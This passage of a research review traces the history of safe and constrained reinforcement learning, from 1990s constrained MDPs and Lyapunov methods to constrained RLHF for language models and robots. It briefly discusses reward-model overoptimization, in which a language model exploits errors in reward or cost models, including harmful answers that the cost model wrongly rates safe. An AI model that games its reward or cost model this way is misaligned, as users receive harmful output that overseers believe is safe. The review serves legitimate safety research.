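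The ages of the references show the same pattern. Only 3 of the 58 works that Ray and colleagues cite date from before 2010: Altman's book, a primer on system safety and a 2008 paper on safe exploration. Chow and colleagues' 2018 paper cites 39 works, 14 of them from before 2010. Part of the difference is that Ray and colleagues present a benchmark, which needs fewer theorems than the proofs in Chow and colleagues' paper.

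Ray and colleagues took one argument from a survey, Pecka and Svoboda's objection to defining safety as the ability to undo every mistake. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel had proposed that definition in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012).

The paper by Moldovan and Abbeel appears in five of the six later lists, one more than Altman. Amodei and colleagues cite it as an example of exploration within safe bounds and mention its simulated Mars rovers as a possible test. Achiam and colleagues cite it to show that safe exploration matters, and Chow and colleagues list it as an application in robot planning. None of them adopted its definition of safety for their own method. The paper helped keep attention on the topic but had little influence on the later algorithms.

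### People on both sides

Several researchers moved between safe reinforcement learning and the new field of AI safety. Abbeel, a co-author of the 2012 paper and later of trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and CPO, also worked with Stuart Russell and others in 2016 on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine must learn what a person wants. John Schulman, the first author of the TRPO paper, helped write the agenda of Amodei and colleagues. Dario Amodei then co-wrote the Safety Gym paper with Achiam and Alex Ray. Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote the agenda, had published a method in 2012 for verifying the behaviour of noisy nonlinear systems within a region, so that group also had some background in control theory.

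In their agenda's pages on safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues cite earlier work by Berkenkamp and his three co-authors on the 2017 paper, by Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, who later co-wrote CPO, and by Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, who co-wrote both Lyapunov papers with Chow. These researchers were therefore already working on the subject when the agenda appeared, and it gave them a wider audience and another reason to continue.

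They gave the agenda little attention in return. Achiam and colleagues cite it for the importance of safe exploration, Berkenkamp and colleagues for the remark that safety remains an open problem, and Chow and colleagues for the need for safety in deployment. By the standard applied to the older literature, all three merely name it. Chow and colleagues' 2019 paper does not cite it. Only Ray and colleagues discuss the concerns of alignment researchers at any length, in their reply to critics of constraints.

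Shared authors explain the continuity from about 2012, but not the link to the 1990s. Altman, Geibel, Wysotzki, Perkins and Barto did not co-write any of the six later works. Borkar and Keith Ross were active in both periods, but their work reached the field by other routes.

### Why the definitions travelled best

The older ideas that survived best were those that textbooks had standardized. Every paper in the table that uses Lyapunov functions cites Hassan Khalil's *Nonlinear Systems*. Berkenkamp and colleagues base their safety proof on a theorem from that book, and the proof does not depend on Perkins and Barto's work. These groups likewise took the CMDP from Altman's book, and the learning algorithms of Gábor, Geibel and Borkar influenced them much less.

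A shared formalism explains this pattern better than surveys or personnel do. Reinforcement learning researchers already knew the ordinary Markov decision process, so they could adopt the constrained version by adding a cost and a limit. Old algorithms were harder to reuse. Chow and colleagues say CMDPs were long neglected because nobody knew how to extend the linear program to large problems with unknown probabilities, and because the Lagrangian method guaranteed safety only in the long run. Once TRPO could train large networks reliably, Achiam and colleagues could combine the old definition with a new algorithm without building on the learning methods developed in between.

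Anyone who wants to maximise one expected total while limiting another will write down much the same formula, whether or not they have read Altman. Citing the book may therefore only give the formula a respectable name. The theorem numbers change between Chow's two papers, which is evidence that Chow's group used the book for more than that. Achiam's group cites the book as a whole, so the citation doesn't show whether they did too.

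### Predecessors that dropped out

Perkins and Barto begin by listing people who had considered the safety and reliability of decision-making agents. Besides Singh and colleagues, the list includes Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who in *The first law of robotics (a call to arms)* (1994) asked researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm a human. Jeff Schneider (1997) and Ralph Neuneier and Oliver Mihatsch (1999) had developed learning methods that avoid highly variable outcomes. In Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), an agent adopted a learned change only if it passed model checking, in which a computer examines a system's possible behaviours. Perkins and Barto later discuss Matthew Kretchmar's doctoral thesis (2000), which combined learning with robust control theory for systems whose dynamics are only partly known.

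| Earlier work | Works that cite it, out of the six |
|---|---|
| Altman, 1998 and 1999 | 4 |
| Perkins and Barto, 2002 | 3 |
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | 1 |
| Singh and colleagues, 1994 | 0 |
| Schneider, 1997 | 0 |
| Neuneier and Mihatsch, 1999 | 0 |
| Gordon, 2000 | 0 |
| Kretchmar, 2000 | 0 |

On this count, the constrained and Lyapunov lines did much better than their contemporaries. But the sample favours them, because most of the later works were included for their use of constraints or Lyapunov functions. A fairer comparison uses only the two works with the closest ties to the alignment community, the agenda of Amodei and colleagues and the Safety Gym paper. Together they cite Altman once and Weld and Etzioni once, and neither cites Gordon or Perkins and Barto. Later interest in Altman's CMDPs can therefore fairly be called "comparatively strong", but the alignment community's interest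 in Perkins and Barto cannot.

The only citation of Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper is a passing one. Amodei and colleagues mention it near the end, among other public calls for research on safety, and remark that it was mainly concerned with classical planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions from an explicit description of the world. The citation shows that the concern was old, but the 1994 paper's technical proposals did not influence later work.

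Gordon's disappearance from the reference lists has a plausible technical reason. Perkins and Barto noted that model checking works best when a system has finitely many states, and doubted whether it would extend to the continuous problems that interested them. Fourteen years later, Amodei and colleagues similarly wrote that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

Yet Berkenkamp and colleagues use a procedure close to Gordon's. They let the agent propose a new policy, check it on a grid of states and trust it only where the check succeeds. Like Kretchmar, they also combine learning with control theory for a partly unknown system. Perkins and Barto had said that this kind of checking during learning distinguished both Gordon's and Kretchmar's methods from their own. The design of Berkenkamp's method is therefore closer to Gordon's and Kretchmar's work, which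 the paper does not cite, than to the Perkins and Barto work it cites.

Gordon's work may also have influenced researchers in software verification. In 2018 Chow and colleagues cited *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning for MDPs* (2016), which Sebastian Junges and others had presented at a conference in that field. Researchers there had their own reasons to read about model checking, and a sample of their papers might contain more citations to Gordon than to Perkins and Barto.

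## Constraints in the training of language models

Safety Gym's costs can be written in code because its simulator detects every contact with objects such as vases. The harms that worried alignment researchers were harder to define. Hand-written rules often omit some kinds of harm or accidentally encourage others, which led to the objection that constraints only move the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function.

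Ray and colleagues proposed learning costs from human judgements and conjectured that such costs would transfer between tasks. They also expected that separating "do" from "don't" would help agents learn safety requirements more easily and meet them more robustly, because a learner that exploits the known structure of a problem has fewer solutions to search. Their experiments used programmed costs and tested neither conjecture. Language models offered a test, since no simple formula can determine whether a paragraph is harmful.

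### Separate labels for help and harm

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

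With a single comparison, people have to weigh everything they care about at once. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a complete answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. They therefore asked their annotators separate questions. The annotators first labelled each response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

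Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. This modestly supports the conjecture that separate requirements are easier to learn.

The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. For a pair in which annotators ranked y as more harmful than y′, it minimises

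−log σ(C(y) − C(y′)) − log σ(s C(y)) − log σ(s′ C(y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s and s′ are +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term pushes the cost of y above that of y′. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Without these two terms a cost limit would mean nothing, because rankings determine only differences. Adding 100 to every cost would fit them equally well.

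### A limit on the average response

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. Since that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

with d = 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A Lagrange multiplier λ then sets the price of harm in the usual way. The same group's *BeaverTails* (2023) had already used PPO-Lagrangian, one of the algorithms from the Safety Gym comparison. In Safe RLHF the update changes the logarithm of λ, which keeps the price positive, and the algorithm divides the whole objective by 1 + λ so that a high price does not make the updates larger.

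The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters. Annotators judged 53.1% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, and after three rounds of training the share fell to 2.45%. The model also became more helpful. Its Elo score for helpfulness, a rating based on human judges' pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B.

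The constraint was not the only cause of the improvement. Each round also brought new labels, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and added the successful prompts to its training.

### Would a fixed weight do as well?

In the fast/slow problem no fixed penalty could single out the best policy, because the agent jumped from one extreme to the other. RLHF is different in this respect. It adds a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model π₀. At a fixed price λ, the best policy then gives response y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

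π₀(y | x) exp( (R − λC) / β ).

This policy is unique and changes smoothly with λ. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, which the original model gives equally often. The bold reply has reward 2 and cost 1, the cautious one has reward 1 and cost −1, and β = 1. At λ = 0.5, the replies remain equally likely and the average cost is 0. At λ = 1.05, the model gives the bold reply a quarter of the time and the average cost is −0.5. Each average cost between the extremes corresponds to a different λ, so a designer who guessed the right λ could train with a fixed weighted sum of reward and cost and get the same policy.

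In theory, constrained training mainly removes the need to search for the right weight, λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reduces the problem to this one-dimensional search and applies the resulting λ while an already trained model generates text. λ corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem if the model generates several complete responses and picks one, but the method is only a heuristic if λ is used to steer each token.

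Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with training runs that used seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The low weights (0.01 and 0.5) and the high ones (5, 10 and 100) improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4. A weight between those tested might have done better still. Because of the division by 1 + λ in its objective, Safe RLHF also holds the model to its original behaviour (1 + λ)/2 times as strongly as ordinary RLHF with the same weight, or 5.5 times as strongly at a weight of 10. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary penalty, this difference may partly explain their poor results at high weights.

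### Stopping before the reward model fails

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimising a language model too far against the second model can lower its gold-standard score, because the language model learns to exploit the second model's errors.

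Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to keep a language model's rewards from rising past the point where its text gets worse. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of its reply matched a reference reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The average of several other measures of text quality stood in for human judgement. As each reward rose, this average improved up to a turning point, which they call the proxy point, and then got worse.

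They then reversed the usual roles, making closeness to the original model the objective and using constraints to require each reward to reach its proxy point. One version let the reward exceed that point, while another required the two to be equal, so the multiplier could become negative and push the reward back down.

Both versions scored higher than ordinary training with the best fixed weights from ten runs. Finding the proxy points had also taken ten runs, so neither method was tuned more than the other. When training lasted three times as long, the constrained method was more stable than the weighted sum, whose weights suited the original duration. Setting the limits 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results.

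Of these studies, this one gives the best evidence that constraints can beat a well-tuned weighted sum, but it used one small model, two simple rewards and an automatic judge. A third version, which maximised the weighted rewards subject to upper limits, did not do as well, so the result depends on how the constraint is written. The method also needs some access to the true objective to find the proxy points.

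### When the cost is a judgement

Predicting what an action will do is usually the hard part for a robot, but it is trivial for a language model writing a single response, because the next state is the old text plus one token. The uncertainty is in the cost; for example, Safe RLHF's final cost model disagreed with the annotators' safety labels on 14% of test responses.

A limit on average cost gives weaker protection in Safe RLHF than in Safety Gym, where costs were never negative. Safe RLHF gives harmless responses a negative cost, which can offset the cost of harmful ones. With a limit of −3, nine responses at −5 allow one at +15. Markov's inequality, which caps the share of very high-cost runs, does not apply because it requires costs that are never negative. The average also depends on the mix of prompts, so a model that meets the limit in training may exceed it for users who ask more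 dangerous questions.

The language model can exploit errors in the cost model as it exploits errors in a reward model. A constraint somewhat reduces the pressure to do so, because the penalty weight falls once the average predicted cost is low enough. But the reward still favours helpful answers, including harmful ones that the cost model wrongly rates as safe.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to keywords. It rated as unsafe a reply that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith. It also rated as unsafe a refusal to help someone access government databases; the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". A language model trained on such scores may learn to avoid warnings.

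They attribute some of the errors to the rankings. Five responses yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels and push a harmless response's score above zero. This argument assumes that each label is counted once, but the formula Dai and colleagues published repeats the labels in every comparison, so the comparisons should not outnumber them. The keyword errors are real whether or not the rankings explain any of them.

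Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model on safety labels alone. Dai and colleagues had tried the scores of a safety classifier and found that they improved harmlessness much less than the combined cost model, so the two groups disagree on this point. Pandit and colleagues also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

maximise J(π) − λ max(0, J_C(π) − d).

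The fast/slow problem shows why this can work where a plain penalty fails. If the agent plays fast with probability f, its return is 2 + 8f and its cost is 10f, with a limit of 3. With λ = 1, there is no penalty up to f = 0.3, so the objective rises with f. Beyond that, raising f adds 10 to the penalty for every 8 it adds to the return, so the objective falls. The maximum is therefore at f = 0.3, as it is for any λ above 0.8.

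Their theorem keeps the violation below ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, λ must be at least 2R_max/ε. In practice they used a moderate λ without calculating R_max, so the certificate in the title does not cover the trained model. It would also apply only to the average, as they acknowledge. Human judges preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons.

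### A limit for each response

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, a method that aims to keep every response within a cost limit. It controls which text the model produces without changing the model's parameters. Like Sauté, it adds the remaining cost budget to the state. Each response starts with a budget of 10, the algorithm subtracts costs as the text grows, and exceeding the budget incurs an infinite penalty. Any policy with a chance of exceeding the budget would have an infinite expected penalty, so an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within budget with probability 1, which is what "almost surely" means.

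The working algorithm cannot search all possible texts. It samples several continuations, uses a large finite penalty, and keeps those that score best on the task and that a small network predicts will stay within budget. With Alpaca-7B, 91% of responses stayed within budget, compared with 100% for the third-round Safe RLHF model, which had already been trained to be harmless. The theorem concerns an optimal policy, whereas a search over a few samples may find no safe continuation, so the other 9% do not contradict it. Safe RLHF's cost model both supplied the costs and scored the responses, so these percentages do not measure what people would consider safe. The InferenceGuard paper leaves deliberate attacks on the model for later work.

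None of these language-model methods uses a Lyapunov function. Perkins and Barto's method needed known dynamics, which text generation has, but it also needed a clear description of the states to reach or avoid. For text, that description would again have to come from a learned judgement. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that in control problems, strict guarantees come mostly from methods with a model of the system, while model-free methods offer probabilistic guarantees.

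### Robots that follow instructions

Constrained training returned to physical tasks with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one in simulated homes with a Lagrangian method, using hand-defined costs for events such as getting stuck in a corner, knocking over fragile objects or touching a hot stove. It compared this model with FLaRe, which trains only for success, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts costs from the reward. The table shows the share of successful runs, followed by the average cost per run.

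| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe with costs in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 0.865; cost 1.9 | 0.822; cost 12.4 | 0.750; cost 4.8 |
| Pick up an object | 0.928; cost 0.4 | 0.912; cost 7.1 | 0.918; cost 7.5 |
| Find and fetch an object | 0.637; cost 8.1 | 0.605; cost 43.4 | 0.450; cost 18.2 |

SafeVLA had the lowest cost and the most successes on every task. The comparison with a weighted sum of reward and cost is less convincing, because the weight was probably a poor choice for the pick-up task. Subtracting costs from the reward on that task led to a slightly higher cost than ignoring them.

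*VLSA* (2025) objects that such training treats safety as a soft goal and proposes explicit limits while the robot acts. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, keep safety in the training but assess it state by state, as the Lyapunov methods did. Their critic estimates a quantity from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory:

V(s) = max over policies of the smallest future safety margin from state s.

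The margin is negative when the robot breaks a rule. If V(s) is negative, no policy can avoid a violation from state s. Where the critic's estimate indicates that the policy's chosen action is safe, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, it uses only the safety estimate, with a multiplier that depends on the average cost. The critic learns from data without a model of the robot, so its estimates carry no guarantee.

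Across five simulated tasks, Tayal and Nambi's method raised the success rate by an average of 0.13 over SafeVLA, counting only successes without a violation. Its average cost was lower on every task. The reductions in their results table average about 48%, although the abstract gives 57%. In one navigation task, they used the same critic as a Lagrangian penalty in every state. Success fell from 0.54 to 0.33 and the cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8, so the choice of where to apply the penalty affected success more than safety.

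Tayal and Nambi's work is relevant to the conjecture about transfer because their costs did not simply carry over from one kind of task to another. The costs came from a vision-language model that rated each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was. Tayal and Nambi used one set of questions for two navigation tasks, another for household robots and a third for a robot arm. Other groups have reused Safe RLHF's cost model with several language models, but always for the same task, judging responses to prompts.

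### Budgets for agents, and released models

Constraints also help save money and computing time. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains systems of language-model agents to minimise cost at a reliability level that the user chooses. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the length of responses. For a response of length L and a budget B, a simple cost is (L − B)/B, but this is negative below the budget and so keeps rewarding shorter responses. With this cost, the model collapsed early in training into extremely short, useless answers. With a clipped cost, it remained stable and finished with slightly higher accuracy, 48.3% against 47.4%, using 2,119 tokens per answer instead of 3,281.

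*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a fixed-weight sum of reward and costs can do badly in comparisons because of how the software combines the scores, even if the weights are sensible. Group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm for training language models, scores several attempts at the same task and rescales the scores by their spread. If four attempts earn the same reward and one of them enters a forbidden area of lava, a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect after rescaling as a penalty of 1. In a test of this kind, the smallest weight tried, 0.01, was enough to make the agent avoid lava almost completely. Rescaling the reward and each cost separately before adding them lets the weights work as intended.

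Most of the language-model safety experiments used small research models. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained had 70 million parameters, and the cost model that judged it was a hundred times larger. These experiments are not evidence that any leading laboratory trains its released models under an explicit limit on harm. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF can include one adjustable penalty weight of this kind, because the penalty for departing from the original model may rise when the model has moved too far. Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, as an example of an approach that needs hand-set weights to balance helpfulness and harm.
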